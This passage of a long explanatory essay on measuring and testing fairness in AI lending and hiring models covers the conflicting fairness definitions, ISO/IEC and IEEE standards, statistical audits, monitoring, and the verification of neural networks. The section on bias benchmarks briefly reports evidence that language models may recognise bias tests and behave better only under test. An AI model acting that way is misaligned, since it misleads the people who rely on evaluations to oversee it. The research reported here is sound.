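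*Equalised odds* requires equal approval rates among the people who would repay, and again among the people who would not:

$$P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid Y=y, G=A) = P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid Y=y, G=B) \quad \text{for } y=0,1$$

The model satisfies this exactly. A looser version, *equality of opportunity*, applies only to the people who would repay.

*Predictive parity* requires approved applicants to repay at the same rate in each group:

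$$P(Y=1 \mid \hat{Y}=1, G=A) = P(Y=1 \mid \hat{Y}=1, G=B)$$

Here the model fails by 17 points.

The bank can therefore accurately report a perfect result on equalised odds, yet applicants from both groups can still object to the model. An applicant from group B can point out that the bank approves her group less often, and one from group A can point out that 37% of the borrowers in group B default, against 20% in his own group, so the bank seems to take more risks for group B.

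The other two definitions concern individuals, and the counts in the table cannot show whether the model meets them. *Individual fairness* requires that people who are alike in all relevant respects receive alike decisions. Cynthia Dwork and colleagues gave it a mathematical form in *Fairness Through Awareness* (2012):

$$D(M(x), M(x')) \le d(x, x')$$

Here $d$ measures how different two applicants are for the purpose of lending, and $D$ measures how different their chances of approval are. If the bank rates two applicants as 0.02 apart, their chances of approval may differ by at most two percentage points. A model with a sharp cut-off breaks this rule, because someone just above the line is certain to be approved and someone just below it is certain to be refused. Defining $d$ is the harder problem, because somebody has to decide how much a year of unemployment should weigh relative to a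 thousand euros of savings, and people who disagree about fair lending will disagree about that too.

*Counterfactual fairness*, which Matt Kusner and colleagues proposed in a 2017 paper of that name, means that the decision would have been the same if the applicant had belonged to the other group. A tester cannot check this only by changing "female" to "male" on the form, because if the applicant had been a man, he might not have taken three years off work to look after children, and so might have a higher income. The definition requires the tester to trace such effects through a causal model, a set of assumptions about what influences what. Two testers with different causal models can reach different verdicts on the same loan refusal, and the loan data alone may not show which is right.

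### Why the definitions conflict

A better model would still not satisfy all three group definitions of fairness at once, as some short algebra shows.

Let $p$ be the share of a group's applicants who would repay, its *base rate*. Let $t$ be the share of those people whom the model approves, and $f$ the share it approves of the people who would not repay. Among approved applicants, let $v$ be the share who repay. Out of every applicant in the group, the model approves a fraction $tp$ who repay and a fraction $f(1-p)$ who do not. Dividing one by the other gives

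$$\frac{v}{1-v} = \frac{t}{f} \cdot \frac{p}{1-p}$$

The odds of repayment among approved applicants equal the odds among all applicants multiplied by $t/f$, which measures how much more readily the model approves people who would repay than people who would default. In the example, $t/f$ is 4 in both groups. Group A's odds are 1:1 among all applicants and 4:1 among approved applicants, so 80% of those approved repay. Group B's odds are 3:7 and 12:7, so 63% repay. Equalised odds requires $t$ and $f$ to be the same in both groups, so $v$ must differ whenever $p$ does, unless the model never approves anyone who would default, in which case all approved applicants repay in both groups.

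Alexandra Chouldechova published this result in *Fair Prediction with Disparate Impact* (2017), starting from the other end:

$$f = \frac{p}{1-p} \cdot \frac{1-v}{v} \cdot t$$

If $v$ is equal between groups and $p$ is not, then $t$ and $f$ cannot both be equal. Suppose the bank requires that 80% of approved applicants in group B repay, as in group A, and still wants to approve 240 of the 300 people in group B who would repay. It can then approve only 60 of the 700 who would not. That is 9%, compared with 20% in group A, so the decisions no longer satisfy equalised odds.

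Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan proved a related result for scores in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (2016). Suppose the bank gives each applicant a probability of repaying, and the scores are *calibrated*: in each group, 70% of the people who score 0.7 repay, and likewise for every other score. The average score in a group must then equal its base rate $p$. If the people who would repay have an average score of $x$, and the people who would not have an average of $y$, then

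$$px + (1-p)y = p, \qquad \text{so} \qquad y = \frac{p}{1-p}(1-x)$$

This gives $y = 1-x$ for group A and $y = \tfrac{3}{7}(1-x)$ for group B. If the people who would repay have an average score of 0.7 in both groups, the people who would not repay average 0.3 in group A and only 0.13 in group B. The two lines meet only at $x=1$ and $y=0$, where the bank knows exactly who will repay. If base rates differ and prediction is imperfect, a calibrated score cannot have the same average in both groups for people who would repay and also for people who would not.

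Demographic parity conflicts with equalised odds for a similar reason. The approval rate is $f + p(t-f)$. If $t$ and $f$ are the same in both groups and $p$ is not, the approval rates match only when $t=f$, which means that the model approves people who would default at the same rate as people who would repay, as in Clifton's random decision. Demographic parity and predictive parity can hold together, but the groups then have different true positive rates. If the bank approved 300 people in each group and 240 of each 300 repaid, it would be approving 80% of the people in group B who would repay and 48% of those in group A.

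Tolerances reduce the conflict but don't remove it. Suppose the bank lets $t$ and $f$ each differ between the groups by five points, and uses the whole allowance to bring the repayment rates closer. In group A, it approves 77.5% of the people who would repay and 22.5% of those who would not. In group B, it approves 82.5% and 17.5%, respectively. Approved applicants then repay 77.5% of the time in group A and 67% of the time in group B. The gap shrinks from 17 points to 11, which is still more than twice the bank's limit.

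In 2016 journalists at ProPublica examined COMPAS, a tool that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. They compared error rates and found that, among defendants who did not reoffend, the tool had labelled Black defendants high-risk nearly twice as often as white ones. The maker replied that a high-risk label was about equally accurate for both groups, a property called predictive parity. Because the recorded rates of reoffending differed between the groups, no further analysis of the data could have shown the tool to be fair by both measures.

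The algebra takes the base rates as given, which people may reasonably reject. If lenders have charged group B higher interest for years, some of its members will have defaulted because of it, and a model that satisfies equalised odds perpetuates the harm. This is an argument for demographic parity. The counterargument is that a loan harms someone who cannot repay it. Only 300 people in group B will repay, so if the bank approved 500, at least 200 would default. We can use statistics to estimate both harms, but not to decide which matters more.

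### What the other documents add

ISO/IEC's first document on the subject, *Bias in AI systems and AI aided decision making* (2021), or TR 24027, leaves the choice open too. It is a technical report, so it sets no requirements. It traces unwanted bias to human thinking, data and engineering decisions, and Smith (2023), in *Operationalising AI bias standards*, counts 23 types of bias in it. The chapter on measurement has sections on equalised odds, equality of opportunity, demographic parity and *predictive equality*, which usually means equal approval rates among the people who would not repay. It has no section on predictive parity, which is a different measure despite the similar name, and the one on which the loan model has its widest gap.

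ISO/IEC's technical specification TS 12791, *Treatment of unwanted bias in classification and regression machine learning tasks* (2024), sets fairness requirements. Its final draft has stricter rules about measurement than any in IEEE's public account of 7003. An organisation must set its acceptance criteria before it evaluates the system and justify them in writing. The criteria must be testable, and any that concern outputs must be quantitative, such as a maximum rate of false positives or false negatives. The organisation must also document why it chose its metrics.

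The most valuable of these rules is to set the criteria before testing. A bank that tests first can search the results for a measure on which its model does well, then write a rationale for choosing it. This is much harder if the bank has already recorded its criteria in a dated document.

ISO/IEC also requires the bank to check the training data for each at-risk group, meaning the people whom unwanted bias could harm. The bank must then test both the model and the whole system around it, because bias can enter through data preparation or through a screen that leads loan officers to rely too much on the score. The test data must be separate from the training data and represent the population concerned. The bank must try extreme inputs for each group, such as very high incomes, and decide in advance what will require it to repeat the whole process.

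A bank can't run these checks unless it knows who belongs to which group. ISO/IEC gives the example of a credit model trained on data that leave out gender and first names. The developers can collect gender separately and use it only for testing. A bank can therefore hide a protected attribute from a model and still check how the model treats each group, though privacy law may limit what the bank can collect.

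ISO/IEC requires the bank to compare the loan model's "functional correctness" between groups, which roughly means how often the model gets the right result. If correctness differs, the bank must inform the relevant stakeholders and explain the difference. The model is right about 800 applicants in each group. In group A it correctly approves 400 and refuses 400, and in group B it correctly approves 240 and refuses 560. Accuracy and both error rates are the same for the two groups, but the share of approvals that turn out well differs by 17 percentage points, so the duty to inform people depends on which metric the bank picks. The gap in approval rates is not a difference in correctness. A bank can still choose approval rates as its metric, since ISO/IEC refers readers to the list in TR 24027, but it doesn't have to.

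IEEE has a separate standard for measuring fairness, IEEE 3198-2025, which IEEE (2025) lists as active since its approval in February 2025. It specifies the common definitions of fairness, how to calculate a metric for each, and test cases with detailed conditions and procedures. This is useful because definitions are easy to get wrong. For example, *An Analysis of the New EU AI Act* (Teodorescu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) describes equalised odds as equal true positive rates and equal false negative rates. The false negative rate is one minus the true positive rate, so the second condition adds nothing. Under this definition, a model could approve 20% of the people in group A who would default and 60% of those in group B, and still pass. With an agreed formula, two testers who have the same data should at least get the same number. IEEE's summary of the standard mentions no pass mark and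 no rule for choosing between metrics.

The European draft, prEN 18283, could eventually matter most, for the same legal reason as the European drafts on transparency. DIN's *Concepts, measures and requirements for managing bias in AI systems* (2026) lists a draft dated November 2026. The draft covers bias in data and bias from choices about the algorithm. It also includes bias that the system's provider and deployer do not want "according to their specification of the AI system". If the specification doesn't mention approval rates, it is unclear whether a 12-point gap in them counts as unwanted bias.

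The drafters also needed the most help with the section on measures of bias. *CEN–CENELEC JTC21 and the EU AI Act Article 10 (Data)* (Davenport, 2025) outlines the draft as it stood in June 2025. Beside that section, James Davenport, who convenes the working group, wrote "help welcomed". There may not be much time to act on any help that comes. The law firm CMS lists bias among the subjects of the drafts that the European bodies have fast-tracked. CEN-CENELEC explain that, for these drafts, a favourable public enquiry replaces the formal vote and any comments wait for the next version, so a flaw that a national member finds in the section on measures during the enquiry could stay in the first edition.

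### Who should choose the measure?

IEEE and ISO/IEC both leave the choice of fairness criteria to the organisation that builds or uses the system. IEEE's point about context supports this, since the bank knows what the loans are for, what a default costs and which groups apply, and a standards committee does not. But the bank also has a stake in the choice. ISO/IEC requires it to set the criteria before it sees the results, yet a bank that knows its base rates can predict that an accurate model will probably look better on error rates than on approval rates. It can then choose error rates in advance and give a reasonable justification.

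One could instead give the people affected a say, as the final draft of TS 12791 partly does. It requires an organisation to declare which stakeholders took part in the decision, and requires those stakeholders to indicate whether they are satisfied with how the system operates. But ISO/IEC attaches no consequence to their answer, and the telemedicine start-up that followed IEEE 7000 showed that a warning from stakeholders may achieve little. Stakeholders will also disagree with each other. Someone in group B who would repay a loan has most to gain from equality of opportunity. A campaigner for that person's district may care more about the total number of loans it receives, and the bank's depositors may care more about how many borrowers default. Consultation can reveal these interests, but somebody still has to rank them.

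Teodorescu and colleagues want users to choose the fairness criteria that suit each application, and they want that choice to be visible. They criticise the EU's AI Act for having no quantifiable fairness metrics and propose a public platform where organisations report yearly self-assessments. A dashboard would show several metrics for each system, let readers filter them by protected attribute, and flag whether anyone had audited the figures. This would make selective reporting harder, because a bank that advertised its equalised odds would have its approval rates on the same page. A rejected applicant still could not tell from the dashboard whether a ratio of 0.76 is acceptable, and the reliability of the self-reported figures would depend on how well they were audited.

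Standards committees could settle the question by naming a metric and a limit, which would make systems comparable and give auditors something definite to check. In *Standardised bias?*, which deals with the limits of the European standards bodies' role under the AI Act, Davis and Schmidt (2025) question how suitable those bodies are for such a task. The worry about legitimacy is serious, because choosing between equalised odds and demographic parity decides who is harmed by the model's mistakes, and the engineers and company delegates on a technical committee have no public mandate to decide that. This worry does not apply to writing down formulas, as IEEE 3198 does, or to requiring organisations to report certain figures.

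EU legislators have a mandate to choose a measure of fairness but have not used it. According to *Rethinking Fairness Metrics for Multi-Class and Multi-Group Assessment* (2026), neither the AI Act nor the regulation that amended it in 2026 specifies how to measure bias. Both leave the choice to providers, standards and ultimately the interpretation of non-discrimination law. A court could therefore decide years later that a bank had used the wrong measure. Lawmakers cannot foresee every context for AI in general, but they could give the task to sector regulators, who already know consumer credit or hiring well. Whoever takes it on has to choose among the three kinds of group fairness, because a rule that demanded all three would be impossible to obey wherever base rates differ, unless lenders approved nobody.

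A regulator for each sector looks like the best of these options. It can take context into account, which IEEE cares about, and it has no stake in whether a particular bank passes. Until one acts, banks could at least publish the whole table instead of one line from it. This would take little extra work, because every group measure comes from the same four counts for each group. The bank's records supply only two of these counts, though, since it sees which approved applicants repay but never learns how many of the people it refused would have repaid.

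## What can test data show about a model's fairness?

Approval rates are the easiest fairness measure to test, because they don't depend on who would have repaid. In the loan example, the model approves 50% of group A and 38% of group B, a ratio of 0.76. Suppose the bank has set a minimum ratio of 0.8, following the rule of thumb from hiring. The measured ratio is below that minimum, but this doesn't establish that the model fails, because the rates come from 1,000 applicants per group and a different 1,000 would have given different rates.

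### From a sample to a decision

To turn the ratio into evidence, the bank needs a sample of applicants, an estimate, an interval that allows for sampling error, and a decision rule that it fixed in advance. The interval for a ratio is easiest to calculate with logarithms:

$$\ln\frac{p_B}{p_A} \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{1-p_A}{n_A\,p_A}+\frac{1-p_B}{n_B\,p_B}}$$

The logarithm of 0.76 is −0.274 and the square root is 0.0513, so the interval for the logarithm runs from −0.375 to −0.174, which converts to ratios of 0.69 to 0.84. *Confidence Intervals for Testing Disparate Impact in Fair Learning* (2018) derives an interval for the ratio without logarithms. That method gives nearly the same result, 0.68 to 0.84.

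A sensible rule is to fail the model if the whole interval lies below 0.8, pass it if the whole interval lies above, and otherwise call the result undecided. This result is undecided because the interval includes 0.8. The interval excludes 1, so the bank can be confident that its model approves group B less often, but it can't tell whether the gap is over the limit.

More data would help. The logarithms of 0.76 and 0.8 are 0.0513 apart, and the interval has to extend less than that on either side of the estimate:

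$$n = \frac{1.96^2\left(\frac{1-p_A}{p_A}+\frac{1-p_B}{p_B}\right)}{(\ln 0.8-\ln 0.76)^2} \approx 3{,}840 \text{ per group}$$

This optimistically assumes that the observed rates will hold in the larger sample. Even if the true ratio is exactly 0.76, about half of all samples of this size will show a higher ratio, and their intervals will again include 0.8. *A Brief Tutorial on Sample Size Calculations for Fairness Audits* (Singh, Xia and colleagues, 2023) therefore includes a term for power, the probability that a test detects a violation that exists. For 80% power, the bank replaces 1.96 with 1.96 + 0.84, which raises the requirement to about 7,850 people per group. Other measures can require even larger samples. In the tutorial's example of a model that predicts income, testing for a gap in true positive rates took about 1.6 times as many people as testing for a gap in approval rates.

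The conclusion also depends on who has the burden of proof. Singh and colleagues suggest that an outside auditor should presume the model fair and look for evidence against it, while an internal team may prefer to presume it unfair and look for evidence of fairness. On the same 2,000 applications, the auditor would report no proof of a violation, and the internal team would report no proof of compliance. Both would be right, so a requirement should state whether the test must prove compliance or only find no proof of a violation.

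Even with an undecided result, a bank that knew nothing else about the model could put the probability that the true ratio is below 0.8 at about 84%. Fan and Wang (2026), in *What Makes a Fairness Gap Actionable?*, combine this probability with the size of the gap, the width of the interval and the number of people in the smaller group. Their rule then recommends repairing the model, monitoring it, collecting more data or doing nothing. In simulations, it reduced the average loss from decisions by 19.2% compared with acting on the size of the gap alone. That figure depends on the weights they gave to false alarms and missed bias, which a bank would have to set for itself. Here, collecting more data looks right, because the gap may well matter and the bank can easily run more applications through the model.

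### Splitting groups by two attributes

Samples shrink quickly when the bank checks combinations of attributes, as IEEE's working group recommends. Suppose the bank compares 500 women in group B with 500 men in group A and finds the same approval rates of 38% and 50%. The interval for the ratio widens to 0.66–0.88. If the sample has only 50 women from group B and the model approves 19 of them, the interval widens to 0.53–1.09, which includes 1, so the bank can no longer show a gap.

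*Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues, 2025) calculates when a subgroup is too small to test for discrimination. If a model refuses half of all applicants, a subgroup of ten needs at least nine refusals for the result to be significant. If it refuses 90%, the subgroup needs at least 35 members, all of them refused. Below that size, no result could demonstrate discrimination. For small subgroups, the paper replaces the usual formula with a Bayesian estimate, whose intervals properly reflect the uncertainty at any size but are still wide.

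Testing more subgroups also produces more false alarms. With two sexes and five ethnic groups, the bank has ten subgroups to compare with everyone else. If each test has a 5% false-alarm rate and the tests are independent, a perfectly fair model has a 40% chance of failing at least one. The bank can correct for this by testing each subgroup at 0.5%, but that makes every confidence interval about 43% wider.

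In *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups*, Herlihy and Dudík (2024) estimate a model's performance on all the subgroups with one regression instead of estimating each subgroup separately. They report considerably more accurate estimates, especially for small subgroups. A simple regression can hide a harm that affects only people with a particular combination of two attributes, so the bank should also use their tests of how well the regression fits.

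### Training methods that can return no model

The bank could also build the test into training. Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues introduced Seldonian algorithms for this in *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines* (2019). The user specifies a maximum failure probability $\delta$ and a measure of undesirable behaviour $g$, which is positive when a model is unacceptable. For the bank, $g$ could be 0.8 minus the approval ratio.

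The algorithm first splits the data in two. It uses one part to find a candidate model that predicts well and looks likely to pass the test. It then uses the other part to calculate a cautious bound on $g$. If the bound is at or below zero, the algorithm returns the candidate, and if not, it returns "no solution found". The guarantee is

$$\Pr\big(g(a(D)) \le 0\big) \ge 1-\delta$$

where $D$ is the data and $a(D)$ is whatever the algorithm returns. Returning nothing counts as acceptable.

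With 1,000 test applicants per group, an approval rate of 50% in group A and $\delta = 0.05$, a candidate model would need an observed ratio of about 0.87 to pass, which is well above the bank's limit.

Thomas and colleagues tested Seldonian algorithms on data from 43,303 Brazilian students, predicting university grades from entrance exams. Standard methods predicted grades that were too high for men and too low for women. The Seldonian versions kept the average errors for the two sexes within 0.05 grade points of each other, with about 95% probability. A second experiment used five definitions of fairness. Two existing fairness-aware methods each violated at least one of them, while the Seldonian algorithms reliably enforced all five without a significant loss of accuracy.

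It is easy to read too much into the guarantee, because it describes the procedure and not the particular model it returns. Suppose every candidate the bank can train is unfair. In 100 runs with $\delta = 0.05$, about 95 might return nothing and five might return an unfair model, and the guarantee would still hold. A bank that reports a pass should also report how often the procedure returned nothing.

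Trying again with the same test data would also make the bank more likely to pass a model that is over the limit. If it tested 20 candidates that were each just over the limit, and each had an independent 5% chance of passing by luck, the chance that at least one passed would be 64%. For this reason, the method in *Fair Representation Learning with Controllable High Confidence Guarantees via Adversarial Inference* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) rules out retesting. It produces a processed version of the data that other people can build models on, and aims to limit the gap in approval rates for every such model. To test a candidate, the method trains an adversary to recover the protected attribute from the processed data.

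In tests on three data sets, with 20 random training samples for each setting, the method stayed within the chosen limit at least 90% of the time, as intended. Several rival methods met the limit on validation data but often exceeded it on new data, which is a good reason to run a separate final test. Twenty runs are few for checking a 90% guarantee, though, because even 20 successes out of 20 would be compatible with a failure rate of 14%.

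These guarantees require the data to be independent draws from the population on which people will use the model. Many also require averages to follow a normal distribution, which they do only approximately. Hoeffding's inequality avoids this requirement but needs nearly twice as much data to estimate an approval rate near 50% with the same precision. Luo and colleagues also assume that their adversary is the best possible one, which they can only approximate. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) applies the same pass-or-return-nothing test to the safety of language models, on the assumption that users' prompts do not change after training.

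### Monitoring a model in use

Once the model is running, the bank will want to keep testing it. If it tests each month's applicants separately at the 5% level, a perfectly fair model has a 46% chance of failing at least one test within a year.

Chugg, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing Fairness by Betting*, solve this problem with an imaginary gambler who bets that the model is unfair. The gambler starts with a wealth of 1. At each step the bank draws one applicant from each group, and the gambler's wealth changes from $K_{t-1}$ to

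$$K_t = K_{t-1}\big(1+\lambda_t(\hat{Y}_A-\hat{Y}_B)\big)$$

where $\hat{Y}$ is 1 for an approval and 0 for a refusal, and $\lambda_t$ is the stake, which the gambler sets from earlier results. If the model approves the applicant from A and refuses the one from B, a gambler with a stake of 0.24 gains 24%. If it does the opposite, the gambler loses 24%. If it treats both alike, nothing changes.

When the true approval rates are equal, the gambler can't expect to make money, and by Ville's inequality the chance that the gambler's wealth *ever* reaches 20 is at most 5%. The bank can therefore check after every pair of applicants, for years, and raise an alarm at 20, with at most a 5% chance of ever raising a false alarm. With approval rates of 50% and 38%, the best constant stake is 0.24, and wealth typically reaches 20 after about 200 pairs. The real method takes longer because it has to learn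 the stake.

That alarm would only show that the rates differ, which the bank already knows. Chugg and colleagues also give a version that tolerates a small difference. To test a limit on the ratio, the bank can bet on $0.8\,\hat{Y}_A-\hat{Y}_B$, which averages zero or less whenever the ratio is at least 0.8. Even with the best stake, an alarm would take about 5,900 pairs. A model close to the limit is still hard to judge with sequential testing, but the bank can stop as soon as it has enough evidence.

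In experiments on credit, census and insurance data, repeating an ordinary test without correction produced far too many false alarms. Halving the permitted error rate for each new test made detection slower than it was with the betting method. The betting method's guarantee also held when the researchers replaced a fair model with an unfair one after 400 steps. The betting method requires either a random sample of applicants or knowledge of each applicant's chance of being sampled, and it can miss a short-lived gap.

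The absence of an alarm doesn't prove that the model is fair, because the bank may not have enough data yet. Pitsiorlas, Sourla and Kountouris (2026), in *Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access*, designed a test that stops when it finds either compliance or violation. For models near the limit, the test often used up a realistic number of queries without reaching a verdict. Pitsiorlas and colleagues don't claim exact error guarantees for their stopping thresholds, so their test gives weaker assurance than the betting method. Henzinger, Karimi and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring of Static Fairness*, provide a running estimate of fairness whose error bound shrinks as data arrive. Their proof covers systems that behave like a Markov chain, in which the next event depends only on the current state.

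### When the data mislead

These intervals and guarantees account for chance but not for a systematic fault in the data. A larger sample would not correct such a fault and would make the bank more confident in a wrong answer.

The bank may not know which group each applicant belongs to. A common substitute, BISG, uses surname and location to estimate the probability that a person belongs to each racial or ethnic group. *Productionized Fairness Measurement Under Privacy Constraints* (2026) describes a system that uses these probabilities directly instead of assigning each person to a category. Assigning people to categories can hide a violation. Suppose the bank guesses the group correctly for 80% of applicants, and its errors are unrelated to the model's decisions. Of the 1,000 applicants it labels A, 800 are from group A and 200 are from group B, and 47.6% are approved. Of those it labels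 B, 40.4% are approved. The ratio of these rates is 0.85, so a model with a true ratio of 0.76 appears to pass.

If the bank knew how often its guesses were wrong, it could correct this example. But guesses based on location may be wrong most often in the districts where the model refuses the most people, and then the simple correction fails. *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits* (2026) reports that earlier research has shown that such proxies alone can only narrow common measures of disparity to a range of possible values. Where the law allows it, it is better to ask a sample of applicants which group they belong to.

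Labels can be missing or wrong too. The bank could find out how many of the people it refuses would have repaid by lending to a random sample of them, but in group B about 90 of every 100 such loans would default.

The records may also be biased. The model refuses 60 people in group B who would repay. Suppose the records wrongly list all 60 as defaulters, perhaps because a lender in their district counted a single late payment as a default. The bank would calculate that the model approves all 240 good payers in group B, compared with 80% in group A, and might conclude that it favours group B. *The Fragility of Fairness* (2024) describes the same problem in hiring, where a company checks its model against past performance reviews. If managers rated some groups unfairly, the model can pass the test by repeating their ratings.

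*Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation* (2026) produced this effect deliberately in models that outline regions in pictures. As label corruption rose from 50% to 75%, the measured gap between groups fell from 11.4% to 10.0%, while the true gap rose from 5.5% to 17.0%. In experiments with tabular data, *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) found that biased labels damaged fairness considerably more than having too few people from the disadvantaged group. Collecting more data from group B is therefore a poor remedy if the new labels have the same fault.

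Finally, the population can change. Suppose that after a recession, the number of people in group B who would repay falls from 300 in 1,000 to 200, and nothing else changes. The model still approves 80% of those who would repay and 20% of those who wouldn't, so it still satisfies equalised odds. But its approval rate for group B falls to 32%, and the ratio drops from 0.76 to 0.64. The bank's original test report, though accurate for the population it tested, would be out of date. *Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift* (2026) proves that when only the base rates within groups change, equalised odds carries over exactly, but some other criteria can drift.

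Some training methods are designed to prepare for such changes. *A Survey on Preserving Fairness Guarantees in Changing Environments* (2022) describes Shifty, a method by Giguere and colleagues that extends the Seldonian test to a population with different proportions of each group. The user must know the new proportions, or at least a range for them. This protection can greatly reduce accuracy. In tests reported in *A Comprehensive View of Fairness through Distributional Stability* (2026), Shifty's accuracy stayed close to 50% on the COMPAS data about reoffending, and on census data it was up to 30 percentage points below that of ordinary training. Monitoring reduces accuracy less, but it detects a problem only after people have been affected.

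### What audits of language models have found

The most detailed recent evidence comes from hiring. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) tested 14 language models released between May 2023 and April 2026. The study used 6,007 real American job postings and up to four pairs of fictitious candidates for each, or 24,024 pairs in all. The candidates in each pair had the same education, work history, age and gender, and differed only in whether their name was typically Black or typically White. Each model had to answer "yes" or "no" to whether a candidate should get a telephone interview.

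| Model | Gap by race, in percentage points (positive favours White names) | Gap by gender, in percentage points (positive favours men) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo (2023) | +2.12 | +1.92 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct (2024) | −3.01 | not singled out |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | −1.04 | −2.12 |
| GPT-5.4-mini (2026) | −0.14 (not significant) | +0.11 (not significant) |

GPT-3.5-turbo was the only model to favour White names. Nine of the 13 later models favoured Black names, though two of those results are no longer significant after correcting for the number of models tested, and four showed no significant gap. On gender, ten of the 12 later models tested favoured women, with the largest gap, 5.80 points, in Claude 3 Haiku. An employer therefore can't assume that a model's bias will favour White people or men, or that a result for one model applies to its successor.

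Pairing makes the estimate of the gap more precise. GPT-3.5-turbo gave different answers in only 1,396 pairs, favouring the White name in 953 of them, and the 95% interval for its callback gap is 1.82 to 2.43 percentage points. The interval would be about three times as wide with separate groups of the same size and a callback rate near one half.

The test is precise because it isolates the effect of a name. A model could score zero and still reject far more real applicants from one group because of differences in their schools or career breaks. Gao and colleagues also used a single prompt and switched off step-by-step reasoning in the GPT-5 models, while employers may use other prompts and leave reasoning on. *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) changes the names on identical résumés too, but also asks the model how qualified each candidate is. Its answers can reveal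 a difference too small to change a yes-or-no decision.

Gao and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Fuster and others of machine learning in American credit markets, which predates the use of language models there. Better prediction increased the disparities between racial groups because some groups benefited more than others, so higher accuracy is not evidence of fairness.

### Do bias benchmarks predict behaviour in use?

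Two well-known benchmarks, CrowS-Pairs and StereoSet, measure whether a language model prefers stereotyped sentences to less stereotyped ones. The evidence suggests that these scores do not reliably predict what a model does in a real task, so they are a poor substitute for an audit, even though an audit takes work. *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (2026) reviews a 2021 comparison of hundreds of trained models, which found no correlation between benchmark scores and task behavior that held across settings. Developers can also improve a benchmark score without changing how the model behaves in an application.

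A model's bias scores depend on the context given in the prompt. *Contextual StereoSet* (2026) tested 13 models and found that all of them stereotyped more when the prompt was set in 1990 than in 2030. For some, changing the intended audience moved the score by 13 percentage points. Models may also recognise a test. *Measuring Bias or Measuring the Task* (2025) found initial evidence that prompts resembling a gender-bias test bring out desirable behaviour that does not persist elsewhere. *Adaptive Generation of Bias-Eliciting Questions for LLMs* (2025) adds that benchmarks built from templates look little like real conversations and make it hard to distinguish a model that knows about a stereotype from one that acts on it.

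A poor score is a reason to investigate, but a good one is weak evidence that a model will treat loan applicants fairly. If the bank uses a language model for screening, it should test that model on loan applications, with the prompt, documents and cut-off it will use in practice, and repeat the test whenever any of these changes.

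## Can fairness be proved of a trained model?

The bank can test its model on any number of applications and still miss an applicant whom the model would treat differently because of her sex. A formal proof can rule this out because it covers every input in a stated range, including combinations of income, age and debt that nobody has submitted. Software can now produce such proofs automatically for small neural networks and simple definitions of fairness, but not yet for large language models.

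The property that researchers most often try to prove is a basic form of individual fairness: two applicants who differ only in a protected attribute must get the same decision. If $f$ is the model, $X$ is the range of inputs and $j$ is the position of the protected attribute, the formula is

$$\forall x, x' \in X:\quad \big(x_i = x'_i \ \text{ for all } i \neq j\big) \;\Rightarrow\; f(x) = f(x')$$

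The formula doesn't include who repaid, so biased repayment records can't distort the result. But the formula is weaker than counterfactual fairness because it doesn't account for the effects the attribute may have had on other factors, such as income.

### A small case

Suppose a model scores each applicant as

$$s = 0.5x + 0.4y + 0.1a$$

and approves anyone who scores at least 0.5. Here $x$ is the applicant's income and $y$ is the repayment record of her district, both scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and $a$ is 1 for group A and 0 for group B. An applicant with $x = y = 0.5$ scores 0.55 in group A and 0.45 in group B. The decision flips with $a$, so the property fails.

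Simple algebra is enough to find every such pair. Being in group A adds 0.1, so it changes the decision only when $0.5x + 0.4y$ is at least 0.4 and below 0.5. This is true for 20% of the possible combinations of $x$ and $y$. The model refuses both applicants in 40% of combinations and approves both in the remaining 40%, so the bank could report that the property provably holds for 80% of the input range.

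If the bank removes $a$ from the score, the property holds everywhere, because the model's output no longer depends directly on $a$. But $y$ may be a proxy for $a$. Suppose incomes are spread evenly from 0 to 1 in both groups, and $y$ is 1 in prosperous districts and 0.5 elsewhere. The model then approves 80% of applicants from prosperous districts and 40% of the others. If 80% of group A and 20% of group B live in prosperous districts, it approves 72% of group A and 48% of group B. The ratio is 0.67, below the bank's minimum of 0.8, even though the proof is correct.

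A bank that can drop the attribute therefore doesn't need verification software to prove this formula. The software becomes useful when the model has to read the attribute, or when the formula also allows small differences in the other inputs. In the second case, two applicants with nearly equal incomes must also get the same decision. A model with a sharp cut-off can't meet this requirement over a continuous range, just as it can't meet Dwork's version of individual fairness. If $x$ and $y$ may each differ by 0.1, even the score without $a$ fails for about a third of the input range.

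### How verifiers treat neural networks

A neural network passes its inputs through layers of units called neurons. In the most common design, each neuron adds up its weighted inputs and passes on the total if it is positive, or zero if it is not. This rule, called a ReLU, makes the network much harder to analyse than a single weighted sum.

Some verifiers use constraint solving. They write two copies of the network as equations, require the inputs to match except in the protected attribute, and use a solver to look for inputs for which the two decisions differ. Any solution is a pair of applicants whom the model treats unequally. If the solver shows that no solution exists, the property is proved. Each neuron may be on or off, so 100 neurons allow up to $2^{100}$ (about $10^{30}$) combinations. Solvers can skip most of them, but the computation needed still rises steeply with the number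 of neurons. Kim, Wang and Wang (2024) found in *FairQuant* that Fairify, an earlier tool of this kind, could certify only networks with up to about 100 neurons.

Other verifiers calculate a lower and an upper bound for each layer in turn, which is much faster but less precise. *Provable Fairness Repair for Deep Neural Networks* (Ma, Xuan and colleagues, 2026) gives an example. One input, $x_1$, lies between 0 and 8, and the other, $x_2$, between −1 and 1. Two neurons compute $x_1 + 6x_2$ and $x_1 - 6x_2$. Each total lies between −6 and 14, and negative totals become 0, so each neuron passes on a value between 0 and 14. The output is 1 minus a tenth of each value, which gives bounds of −1.8 and 1. But the true minimum is −0.6, because one neuron reaches 14 only when $x_2 = 1$ and the other only when $x_2 = -1$. In larger networks, this imprecision can make the bounds too wide to be useful.

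FairQuant tightens the bounds by splitting the input range. For each region, it calculates one range of outputs for women and another for men. If both ranges lie on the same side of the cut-off, every pair in the region gets equal treatment. If they lie on opposite sides, every pair gets unequal treatment. Otherwise, the tool halves the region and tries again.

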